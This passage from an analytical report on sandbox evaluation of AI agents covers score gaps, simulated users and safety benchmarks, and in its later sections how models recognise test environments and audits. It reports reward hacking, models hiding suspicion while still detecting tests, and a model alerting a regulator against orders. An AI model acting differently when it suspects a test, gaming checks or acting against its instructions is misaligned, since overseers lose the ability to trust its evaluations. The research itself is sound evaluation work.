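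A sandbox can also be too permissive if it doesn't enforce memory limits. One of the banking services exceeded its allotted 512 mebibytes of memory in 6 of 10 rounds. Amazon's service stops a program that exceeds its hard limit, but the program kept running in the imitation.

A contract should state the processor time, memory and total time available to each trial, and evaluators should record what each trial actually received. Otherwise, a difference between two agents' scores may come partly from differences in the computing resources they had.

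The specification should also state any timing rules. Ding and colleagues require a service to stay ready for a set period, because a program that keeps crashing and restarting can briefly look healthy. In the first version of FDE-Bench, 29 tasks enforced such a period without stating it in the specification. The researchers added it to the specification and reran all seven models on those tasks.

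A sandbox can easily imitate throttling if the service publishes its limits. It can refuse the eleventh deletion in a second, as in the earlier contract for deleting a storage bucket. But a live service may also slow down because other customers are busy, and a provider outside the cloud company can't know when that will happen.

### Faults

Evaluators inject most faults on purpose. Clark and colleagues recommend injecting defects rather than symptoms. A tool that repeatedly kills a program produces a realistic symptom, but the agent can fix it only by stopping the tool. If the program has a wrong setting or faulty code, the agent can find the cause and correct it, as an engineer would. SREGym has 47 basic faults, which can be applied to its services in 3,623 combinations. The researchers have validated 90 problems from start to finish.

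These problems include 13 that involve new kinds of failure, such as faulty hardware and retry storms. Without background disturbances, Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 28.2% of these 13. The rate for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. The size of the drop is uncertain because each agent had only 39 runs on the new failures. With the disturbances on, Claude Code's rate on the same 13 problems rose to 48.7%. Disturbances should not make a problem easier, so chance may account for much of this change.

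A simulated fault may also leave less evidence than a real one. One SREGym problem imitates a failing disk by making some reads fail. In three runs each, Claude Code and Stratus, an agent designed for such repairs, blamed the application and never suggested inspecting the disk. But if the injector only makes the software's read requests fail, the disk's own health record would show nothing wrong, and an agent that did inspect the disk might rule out the correct diagnosis. The provider can test for this before the run by injecting the fault and checking each place where a real one would leave traces.

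### Other operators and outside vendors

In production, an agent shares the system with people and other agents. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Microsoft's Azure cloud in which two sessions each tried to add a different subnet, a section of a network, to the same virtual network at the same time. Azure accepted one request and rejected the other with an HTTP 409 error because another operation on that network was still in progress. An emulator that treats each subnet as an independent record would accept both.

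The test ran six operations from three sessions. Running them one at a time took 33.03 seconds. Running each as soon as its stated prerequisites were complete took 18.33 seconds, but a conflict caused one operation to be rejected. With a coordinating program that accounted for the conflict, all six succeeded in 25.55 seconds. These figures come from a short preliminary trace, but the rejection is easy to turn into a contract clause and a probe.

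A script can imitate simultaneous calls, but it reproduces a colleague's intentions poorly. Li, Liu and colleagues describe one agent that wants to delete a virtual machine while another wants to delete and recreate it. The first agent's deletion may fail because the machine is already gone. If that agent keeps retrying, it will eventually delete the replacement. A human colleague might notice and object, or might assume that someone else had approved the deletion. The evaluator can script either response but cannot establish which one would occur.

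Production also includes the people who report problems, and their reports can be wrong. In 72 of FaulT-Bench's 200 scenarios, the ticket describes a fault in a healthy network. SADE, an agent built for network troubleshooting, diagnosed a fault in 24% of the healthy networks, and Claude Code did so in 11%. Rewriting the tickets changed accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points. The amount of checkable detail in a ticket mattered more than how confident the writer sounded. A sandbox with only accurate tickets would miss these errors, even if it reproduced the network faithfully.

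Companies also depend on services they do not control, such as payment processors and software download sites. A sandbox can replace these with recorded replies, which Zhang describes as fast, cheap and consistent, though they cover only the interactions that were recorded.

A complete outage is also easy to imitate. Fagbola froze the emulated AWS services for 45 seconds and attempted eight transfers between accounts. All eight appeared to fail during the outage, but in every run one had gone through. The software's health checks reported no problem throughout. The software also treats a repeated transfer as new unless the caller supplies an identifier, so an agent that retried could move the money twice. Partial failures, in which a vendor answers some requests and delays others, take many more forms than a sandbox can include.

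Some benchmarks use the real vendor for part of the environment. In FDE-Bench, agents can download software from approved sites through a proxy that logs each request. The researchers fix the versions of the base images and rerun the reference solutions before an evaluation to check whether anything on those sites has changed. However, the builds used for grading had unrestricted internet access, so a submission that downloads a file from an unapproved site could fail when the agent tests it but succeed when the grader builds it.

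### What evaluators can check, and when

The table sorts the properties by when an evaluator can get evidence about them. Properties in the second column still need rechecking after any change to the sandbox or production.

| Property | Can be checked before a run | Can only be monitored during a run | Not established in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| API behaviour | Which operations exist, and how they answer recorded calls | Whether the agent makes calls outside the covered set | Replies that nobody has recorded or documented |
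| Permissions | Refusals of forbidden calls, under several identities | Which permissions the agent tries to use or change | The effect of wider company rules that the provider did not copy |
| Configuration | Match with production's files, and the effect of each setting on a probe | Changes that the agent or another program makes | Changes in production after the comparison |
| Topology | Machines, connections and software versions | Whether every machine and connection stays available | The behaviour of managed parts that only the cloud company can run |
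| Data volume and history | Size, structure and number of records | Leftovers that build up as the agent works | Irregularities that nobody knows production has |
| Traffic | The planned rate and mix of requests | The load that the system actually receives | How real users react when the service fails |
| Latency and throttling | Processor and memory limits under load, and published quotas | The delays and resources in each trial | Slowdowns caused by the cloud's other customers |
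| Faults | Whether the injector works and leaves the expected traces | Whether the fault takes hold and lasts until the repair | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Other operators | The reply to scripted simultaneous calls | The order in which calls arrive | What real colleagues would intend or decide |
| Outside vendors | Replies to recorded requests, and the effect of a complete outage | Requests that no recording covers | Future changes and unfamiliar partial failures |

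## Representativeness and whether scores carry over

A sandbox can answer every call exactly as production would and still give a misleading score. Suppose a provider clones a company's entire storage account, and an evaluator asks an agent to delete 100 buckets in the clone, 90 of them empty. In production, 70% of the buckets the agent has to delete contain files. The agent succeeds with 95% of empty buckets and 40% of full ones in both systems, so its success rates are

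$$\text{sandbox: } 0.9\times 95\% + 0.1\times 40\% = 89.5\%,\qquad \text{production: } 0.3\times 95\% + 0.7\times 40\% = 56.5\%.$$

Fidelity is perfect here, and the whole 33-point difference comes from the mix of tasks. The evaluator could solve the problem by publishing the two rates separately, so that each deployer could weight them by its own mix, but this works only for differences that somebody thought to separate.

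Benchmark tasks can also be worded differently from real requests. According to *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from companies' production requirements, real requests are loose business descriptions with unstated constraints, and the information they require is spread across several documents. For example, a manager might ask an agent to delete "the old buckets" where a benchmark might list which ones to delete.

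A claim that an environment is representative has to name a use, a population of tasks and a set of agents. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, borrows the term "predictive validity" from psychological testing and uses it for whether an agent's score predicts its performance in deployment.

### The gap for one agent

Liu and colleagues define the gap for an agent π as its score in simulation minus its score in reality, on the same measure. In the notation used here,

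$$G(\pi)=J_{\text{sandbox}}(\pi)-J_{\text{production}}(\pi).$$

A positive gap means the sandbox overstates the agent's success. Any of the four channels described earlier can contribute to the gap, and so can the mix of tasks.

The gap depends on the agent because agents rely on different parts of the environment. Suppose the faulty mock, which deletes buckets that contain files without returning an error, has the same mix of tasks as production. A careful agent looks inside each bucket and asks for approval if it finds files. It succeeds 80% of the time in both systems, so its gap is zero. A hasty agent tries to delete each bucket without looking inside and gives up if the deletion fails. It scores 100% in the mock and 30% in production, a gap of 70 points. A provider who measured the gap with only the careful agent would have reported no problem, and an evaluator comparing the two agents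 in the mock would have picked the hasty one, which does worse in production.

### Order and level

A sandbox score can be misleading even if every agent's score drops by the same amount in production. Three agents that score 90%, 80% and 70% in a sandbox might score 60%, 50% and 40% in production. A team using the sandbox scores to pick the best agent would still pick correctly. But a company that requires 75% success would approve the first two, and they would fall 15 and 25 points short in production.

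The usual correlation coefficients don't detect this 30-point gap. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely paired scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their ranks, so both equal 1 in this example. The average gap can also be zero when the order is reversed. This would happen if the sandbox scores were 71%, 70% and 69% and the production scores were 69%, 70% and 71%.

If the gap between sandbox and production scores were known and constant, a deployer could subtract it from any sandbox score to estimate the production score. But establishing that the gap is constant requires production results for several agents, as does checking that agents rank in the same order in both settings. A random ranking would match the production order one time in six for three agents and one time in 24 for four.

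The practice of correlating simulated and real results comes from robotics, where real trials are slow and can damage equipment. Researchers run the same control programs in a simulator and on a robot, then compare the scores. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists several simulators tested this way. SIMPLER's reported correlation is strong for programs that handle objects. RoboWorld, which generates video of the robot and has a model judge it, has a reported Pearson correlation of 0.989.

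A test's scores can correlate highly with real performance without helping anyone choose between similar systems. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) examines whether an error measure computed offline predicts how well a real robot arm performs. Versions trained on more data should have lower error and succeed more often, so the two could be correlated even if the error measure were useless for comparing equally trained versions. The study therefore recalculates the correlation after subtracting the average for each amount of training data. Evaluators of AI agents need a similar check, because deployers usually choose between models of similar ability, whereas this year's best model would outscore one from three years ago in almost any sandbox.

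### How many production tasks a check needs

To estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent tasks. For a rate of 70% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 323. A margin of 10 points needs only 81. An operator whose agent handles two incidents a week would take about three years to collect 323, and by then the agent and the production system would both have changed.

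Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one when results from the same task are correlated. If *m* attempts at each task have a correlation of ρ with one another, the evaluator needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many attempts in total as it would if all attempts were independent. With three attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so the check needs about 646 attempts on 216 tasks.

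The gap between sandbox and production success rates is harder to estimate than a single rate, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose the true rates are 80% in the sandbox and 70% in production. With separate sets of tasks, estimating the gap to within 5 points takes about 569 tasks in each system. Using the same tasks in both reduces the noise. If 15% of tasks succeed only in the sandbox and 5% only in production, about 292 pairs are enough. An operator could create such pairs by rebuilding each production incident in the sandbox after engineers have dealt with it, if the logs record enough of the original conditions.

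Extra sandbox runs can also make an estimate from a small production sample more precise. If the production tasks happened to be easy, the agent's sandbox results on those tasks will tend to be better than its sandbox average, and the evaluator can correct for this. Statisticians call this method a control variate. With unlimited sandbox runs, the number of production tasks required is multiplied by about 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between sandbox and production outcomes on the same tasks. In the example above, *r* is about 0.49, which reduces the number from 323 to about 245. The evaluator would need about 62 tasks if *r* were 0.9 and almost all 323 if it were 0.1. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a robotics experiment in which adding simulated runs did not improve precision when the correlation was low. The paper recommends that reports state how many paired real trials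 exist, if any.

### Simulated users and real people

Some of the best paired evidence on AI agents concerns one part of the environment, the simulated user. In tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, an agent provides customer service for an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in tau-bench's 165 tasks and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, with the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same grader throughout.

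The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators. The highest of its many simulator scores, 77.8%, was about 14 points above its score with people, but was not typical. The simulators volunteered more information and complained less than people did. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three.

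One might conclude that developers should make simulators talk more like people. But resembling people and predicting an agent's success turned out to be different things. To measure the second, Zhou and colleagues adapted the expected calibration error, which groups tasks by difficulty and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b w_b\,\bigl|\,s_b^{\text{human}}-s_b^{\text{simulated}}\bigr|$$

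Here *s<sub>b</sub>* is the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty *b*, and *w<sub>b</sub>* is the share of tasks at that difficulty. Comparing different groups of people gave an error of 0.081. GPT-4o came close, at 0.096, although its writing style was very unlike a person's. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall, but its error was 0.172. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers told another simulator to reveal information gradually and show frustration. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. An evaluator who wants to predict success rates should therefore compare the success rates obtained with simulators and with people, rather than how similar their conversations are.

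In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants.

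The 45.2% success rate with people should be compared with the simulated average for the same 18 tasks, not with the rates on the full set. That average is 50% by design, because the researchers picked three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%. The gap is only about 5 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and the expected calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be an artefact, since an agent that fails a task five times partly through bad luck will tend to do better in any new test. That can't easily explain the fall at the 60% level, although three tasks per level is a small sample.

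The results also differed by dialect. Success was 50.6% for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A shop with customers from both dialect groups would need to know which group a simulator represents.

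Both studies measure only what the simulated user contributes to the gap. The people were playing a role, and the shop's database was still a simulation. The grader was also unreliable in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Of the conversations that the grader marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successes. Of those it marked as passes, people judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes.

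Caban argues that errors in tasks, simulation and grading multiply. A test that keeps 70% of the valid signal at the first stage, 80% at the second and 75% at the third would retain at most 42%. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem. It can't be used to calculate *G*, because errors in a score can offset each other. For example, a lenient simulator and a harsh grader could produce the right success rate by accident.

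### Live tools and live customers

*MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer requests about places and routes, compares recorded or simulated tool replies with live ones. On 100 tasks, GPT-5.3-chat's results in the two conditions differed by at most 0.024 on each of five measures, all scored from 0 to 1. Several scores were slightly higher with the recorded or simulated replies. These small differences are encouraging for tools that mostly look things up. An agent that changes a cloud account is a harder case, because its earlier actions affect later replies.

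Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, comes closest to a full production check. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank uses language models as judges to score new versions of its support agents offline. It then compares the successful versions with existing agents on live customers. For questions about card delivery, customer satisfaction rose by 37 points over earlier versions, and the share of requests resolved without a human rose by 29 percentage points. The company reports a strong correlation between offline scores and live results.

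This is good evidence that offline testing can guide development, but the data come from the company itself. They also cannot be used to calculate *G*, because the offline and live measures use different scales. If later versions were generally better on both measures, the correlation may overstate how well the offline score separates two similar versions. One of the bank's five agents resolved slightly fewer requests without a human when it went live, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to temporary failures in requests to the language model. A test that scores only conversations could easily miss such a problem.

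For agents that operate infrastructure, a limited search found no study that ran the same agents in a sandbox and in production and reported both scores. Clark and colleagues report results from a sandbox, and Akshathala and colleagues report results from a live system. One reason may be that companies with production results often have no benchmark scores to compare them with. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams in the case studies used no benchmark set and evaluated their agents through live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring.

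*CARE* (2026) describes a procedure for customer-service agents that infrastructure teams could adapt. A new version of an agent that passes its offline tests serves part of the live traffic while the current version serves the rest. Because both run at the same time, a change in production affects both. An infrastructure team could assign low-risk incidents to two agents at random, then rebuild the same incidents in the sandbox and run both agents on them. Repeating this for several agents would show whether the sandbox results match the agents' ranking in production, their scores there, or neither.

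### Do realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

If unrealistic environments hide dangerous behaviour, a good safety score in one could be falsely reassuring. In their review of safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues conclude that measured rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher in higher-fidelity environments. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, where agents using real tools inside containers behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks where a safety problem could arise. The figure was 23.9% in ToolEmu, where the tools are imitated.

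Comparing these two numbers can't isolate the effect of fidelity, because the benchmarks use different tasks, models and scoring methods. The 50–86% is a range of results, whereas the 23.9% is the result for the safest agent that ToolEmu's developers tested. Agents in OpenAgentSafety also had a browser and a command line, which gave them more ways to do harm.

The review contains a better comparison, of the same twelve models on several benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test resistance to hidden instructions. In AgentDojo, which the review classes as the more realistic, attacks succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In InjecAgent, they never succeeded against ten of the twelve models. This fits the claim, but the attacks and tasks differ between the two benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench does not fit the claim, because it is in the less realistic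 group and yet its agents had an average safety score of only 30.4%. Only five of the 40 benchmarks in the review use containers or live systems, which is too few to establish a trend.

The claim has a plausible mechanism. An agent may appear safe because it is too incompetent to complete a harmful action, which WASP, a test of web agents, calls "security by incompetence". A sandbox with broken or missing tools could also make an agent appear safe. A mock without permission checks could have the opposite effect, because it lets an agent do damage that production would block. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with the same grader, and change only the environment.

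The review also tested whether four benchmarks rank models alike. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was among the safest models at refusing harmful requests but among the most vulnerable to hidden instructions. The low value is partly due to InjecAgent, where most models tied at zero. The benchmarks cover different risks, so each ranking could be correct for its own risk, and a deployer needs the ranking for the risk it faces.

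### The dispute over realism

Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how far test results apply to everyday conditions. Critics of agent benchmarks doubt that the benchmarks have this property, though they describe it in other words. *AlphaEval* argues that researchers have paid little attention to evaluating agents as companies deploy them. Li and colleagues describe benchmark results as only weakly connected to production and note that nobody has validated them against data on real incidents. On this view, evaluators have given up realism for tests that are cheap to run and repeatable.

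Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, reply that controlled and live tests support different claims. To show that one model is better than another, an evaluator has to hold everything else constant, including the environment. BrowseComp, a test of web research, lets agents search the live web, so a wrong answer could be due to the model or to a missing page. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. However, the results of a controlled test do not guarantee how either model will perform in conditions that were not tested.

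The reply is a sound defence of controlled tests, but it accepts that a model's win in a fixed environment does not establish that it would win in production, which is what matters most to a deployer. Wind-tunnel results are useful in aircraft design partly because engineers have compared them with flight tests, and there is little comparable evidence for agents. Zhu and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which testers declare a set of conditions in advance and check whether a result holds across all of them. For an infrastructure agent, the set might include a quiet cluster, a busy one and one with slow commands. A ranking that holds across the set is more likely to hold in production, but only for the differences the set includes.

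Critics can also overrate live tests. A month of production samples only some of the conditions the agent will eventually meet. If no disk fails that month, the test provides no evidence about how the agent handles failing disks. For rare emergencies, a sandbox with good simulated faults may represent the intended use better than an ordinary day on the live system.

### Tuning agents on the test

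A correlation between sandbox and production scores describes only the agents measured. If developers then use the sandbox to improve their agents, the correlation can weaken. An official certificate would make this more likely, because a high score in a certified environment would be worth money. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

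A sandbox score equals the production score plus the gap between the two, so a developer can raise the sandbox score by improving the agent or by widening the gap. With the faulty bucket mock, a developer who rewards success in fewer steps will favour versions of the agent that never check a bucket's contents, and these would fail more often in production.

A simple model shows how the effect grows. Suppose a developer tries many versions of an agent and keeps those with the best sandbox scores. If production success *T* and the gap *G* vary independently among the versions and follow normal distributions, the share of the sandbox improvement that carries over to production is, on average,

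$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(G)}=r^2,$$

where *r* is the correlation between sandbox and production scores. At a correlation of 0.9, 81% carries over, so a 10-point gain in the sandbox is worth about 8 points in production. After months of tuning, the remaining versions may all be about equally skilled and differ mainly in how well they exploit the sandbox. If the variance of *T* falls to a third of the variance of *G*, the correlation drops to 0.5 and only a quarter of any further gain carries over.

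There is little direct evidence of how quickly this happens to AI agents. Zhou and colleagues warn that unrealistic simulated users could lead developers to optimise agents in the wrong direction, but they did not tune an agent to test this. Nubank repeatedly revised its agents using offline scores and its customers' satisfaction still rose, which is a reason not to assume the worst. The bank also tested new versions on live customers, so it could have noticed if offline scores had stopped tracking satisfaction.

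Evaluators can slow the process by keeping some tasks, and preferably a separately built environment, hidden from developers. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar separation for simulated users, with one set of human conversations for improving the simulator and another for evaluating it. They also suggest comparing many agents with simulators, then checking the ranking by having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. For a certified environment, that check would have to include agents tuned on it, because a correlation measured on earlier agents may not hold for them.

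## Whether the agent can tell the environment from production

Distinguishability, or how well an agent can tell the environment from production, is separate from fidelity. Suppose a provider copies a storage service so exactly that no probe can find a difference in how it responds, then fills it with forty buckets named `test-01` to `test-40`, all created that morning. Every response is correct for the service's state, but an agent that lists the buckets has good reason to think it is in a test, because production is never in a state like this. A real account has logs from years ago, names in several styles, and requests that don't quite make sense.

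An environment can also differ from production in ways an agent cannot detect. The mock payment service wrongly approves a charge of $100.01, but an agent cannot tell from the reply that the real service would have declined the charge.

### When recognition matters

Recognising the sandbox doesn't help an agent find a wrong port, so it would distort a test of that ability mainly if the agent failed on purpose. Recognition matters much more in tests of what an agent chooses to do. The agent in the earlier example, which asked for approval only in what looked like a test cluster, would pass every time and still be dangerous in production.

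Anthropic warns that tests may overestimate a model's safety if the model can recognise them as tests. The warning appears in its notes on an update to Petri, an open-source tool for auditing how models behave. In a Petri audit, one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools, while the target model responds. Much of the recent evidence on whether models can tell tests from production comes from such audits. A sandbox that runs real software should produce tool replies that are harder to recognise as fake than simulated ones, but a model can still recognise the sandbox from its names, dates and tidy tasks.

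### Asking a judge which record is real

The simplest measure is how often the target says that it suspects a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study found such remarks in 17–21% of audits for some models. This is a lower bound on how often models notice a test, because they can notice without mentioning it, a point for which the paper cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

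In a paired test, a judge, usually another instance of the target model, reads one record from a test and one from real use, and says which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test record, so it should be about 50% if the judge cannot tell them apart. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found an average win rate of 4.6% for audits of reward hacking, in which a model games the check on its work instead of doing the task. The judges therefore chose the real record in about 95% of pairs.

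In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the audit as the real record in 66% of pairs, and in 83% after they had made the audits more realistic. A judge that is wrong 83% of the time can tell the two kinds of record apart but swaps their labels, so a rate well above 50% is not a sign of extra realism.

A judge can also score individual tool results. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote a prompt that gives the judge a coding session so far and the next tool result, and has it estimate how likely the result is to be real. This can show a provider which results to fix, but it can miss clues that appear only over a whole run. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an auditor with a tool for writing more lifelike user messages. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole audits didn't become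 more realistic, because the story's structure and the harmful scenario still revealed that they were tests.

In some ways, the judge in the paired test has an easier task than the agent. The judge knows that one record is a test and can compare it with a real one, while the agent sees only one environment and may not be looking for clues. If the clues follow normal distributions with equal spread, a judge that is right about 90% of pairs would be right about only 82% of single records. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the paired result as closer to an upper bound on what the agent notices. But the agent can also investigate, for example by checking how long a machine has been running or when someone last edited a file, while the judge sees only what an earlier run revealed.

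### What a result at chance level would establish

If even the best possible judge could do no better than guess, the sandbox and production scores would have to match. To see why, use the grader itself as a judge. Show it one record at a time, half of them from each system, and guess "sandbox" whenever it passes a run and "production" whenever it fails one. If the agent passes more often in the sandbox, this guess is right with probability ½ + ½(*J*<sub>sandbox</sub> − *J*<sub>production</sub>). The best judge, with accuracy *a\**, does at least as well, and the same argument works with the guesses reversed, so

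$$|J_{\text{sandbox}}-J_{\text{production}}|\ \le\ 2a^*-1.$$

An actual judge may perform far worse than the best possible one. The hasty agent scored 100% in the faulty bucket mock and 30% in production, so a judge that guessed from its pass or fail alone would be right 85% of the time. A language model that looked only for odd names and dates might score 50% on the same records, which is no better than chance. Chance-level performance by one judge therefore shows only that this judge, with this prompt, found no usable clue.

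### Making simulated audits harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two ways of making Petri audits more realistic. In *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts four versions of each action. Each draft goes through two rounds in which an instance of the target model criticises it and the auditor revises it. The target model then compares the versions in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. The researchers ran 149 scenarios on each of four targets and compared the results with 20 real chatbot conversations and 20 real coding sessions.

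| Target model | Realism win rate, ordinary audits | Realism win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Critique refinement also beat a baseline that used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with several branches. On a smaller set of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6, the baseline's most realistic branch reached 18%, while critique refinement reached 28%. But the refined audits did not always test what they were supposed to. For GPT-5.5, the auditor's score for following its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The gains in realism persisted in audits that stayed close to their instructions.

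The other method, Meridian Labs' *Dish*, runs the target inside the software it is deployed in, such as Claude Code, so the target sees its usual system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still controls the scenario. In 24 coding scenarios, Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. It had little effect on how often targets voiced suspicion.

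Many of these scenarios are dramatic, such as those that give the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere, so a judge could recognise them without examining the environment. To remove that clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each copy with its original. Neither method alone reached a win rate of 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the simulated environment was recognisable even when the task was real.

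An agent can recognize a test without saying so. In a variant with eleven rounds of critique, Opus 4.7's average score for voicing suspicion fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, but it still picked out the audit in 89% of pairs. If a provider revises an environment until the agent stops mentioning tests, the agent may still be able to tell it from production.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

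An agent that recognises a test may not behave differently. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which raised the average win rate (how often judges took an audit for real use) from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is some reassurance about reward hacking, but the judges still recognised about two-thirds of the audits, so models that change their behaviour when tested could have kept doing so.

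Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, on a subset of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 0.23 to about 0.35 out of 1 in the refined audits, while GPT-5.5's score fell. The refined audits also made different requests, so not all of this change should be attributed to the models no longer recognising the test. In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary version makes this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses nine times. The refined version reads like normal online retail, and Sonnet 4.6 returns a ranked list of sellers before it catches itself a turn later. It may have complied because it didn't notice the harm, rather than because it didn't recognise the test.

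The same problem makes GPT-5.5's improvement hard to interpret. In an ordinary audit set in a power station, the model found evidence of falsified emissions figures and alerted the regulator against orders. The refined version contained no such orders and no falsified report in progress, and the manager was reachable. There, GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel. Comparing the two versions doesn't show how it would have acted if the refined audit had presented the same crisis.

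A cleaner experiment would change only the clues. An evaluator could run the same deletion task in two copies of an account, one with names like `test-01` and one with ordinary names and old files, and compare how often the agent asks for approval. Any difference would measure how much those clues affect whether the agent asks. If there were none, the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the agent had recognised both copies as tests or neither.

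### Plausible conditions and faithful implementations

An environment can look artificial because its situation is unlikely or because someone built it badly. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) rates the two separately. It studies command-line agents by changing one condition that a successful run had relied on, without telling the agent. In one task, a script intercepts a standard command and stops it from starting a server. An administrator might well block a command, but an agent that looks around will find the original program still in its usual place, which could seem odd.

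GPT-5.5 scored each change once, from 1 to 5, for *occurrence plausibility* (could this happen in practice?) and *realization fidelity* (does the implementation reproduce it faithfully?). Across 345 tasks, the scores averaged 3.77 for plausibility and 4.44 for fidelity. The same model had designed and implemented the changes, so its scores may be too high.

Scoring the two problems separately is useful because they need different remedies. A provider can rebuild a crude implementation. If the condition itself is unlikely, the evaluator has to choose another one or accept that the agent may recognize the test, which is often unavoidable when testing rare emergencies. Neither score measures whether the agent can tell the environment from production, because a common fault can be perfectly implemented in a cluster that is obviously twenty minutes old.

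### Tests built from production records

Evaluators can build a test from a real setting instead of inventing one. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two examples. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes the start of real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next response. Models showed awareness of being tested at rates close to those in production traffic. This comparison matters because a model may sometimes suspect a test even in ordinary use. *LURE* (2026) replays records of agents at work and adds the test request at the end.

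When a test opens with a recorded production session, an agent that operates infrastructure may, after the recording stops, make a call that nobody made in the original session. To answer that call, the provider needs a faithful environment in the same state as production was at that moment, including its history. The opening will look real because it came from production, but the agent may still notice the change to simulated replies.

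### Could a contract include a distinguishability clause?

Most clauses describe the environment alone, or the environment and production, but whether an agent can tell the two apart also depends on the agent. Ordinary Petri audits fooled Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 1%, so verifying such a clause with one model is little evidence that it holds for another, and a provider would have to repeat the test for each new model.

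Ahlqvist and colleagues found that win rates also changed with the choice of judge and even with the order in which a record listed its messages and tools. Rankings could be inconsistent too. In tests on Opus 4.7, the judge preferred Dish's copies of coding sessions to ordinary Petri copies in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but Dish's copies beat the real sessions slightly less often than the Petri copies did (13.6% against 15.8%). Realism may have several dimensions that a single number cannot capture.

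A clause could still specify a procedure, including the model, the judge's prompt, the tasks and the source of the production records, and require the evaluator to publish the result for each model tested. A requirement that the judge perform at chance would take many comparisons to verify. Even if the judge scored exactly 50%, an evaluator would need about 384 independent pairs to show that the true rate lay between 45% and 55%. The requirement would also be hard to meet for the stronger models. In the 149 scenarios, the judge was fooled by refined audits in only 7% of pairs for Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Refined copies of ordinary coding sessions fooled it more often, but when Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each copy with all 50 real sessions, the rate for Opus 4.8 was still only about 27%.

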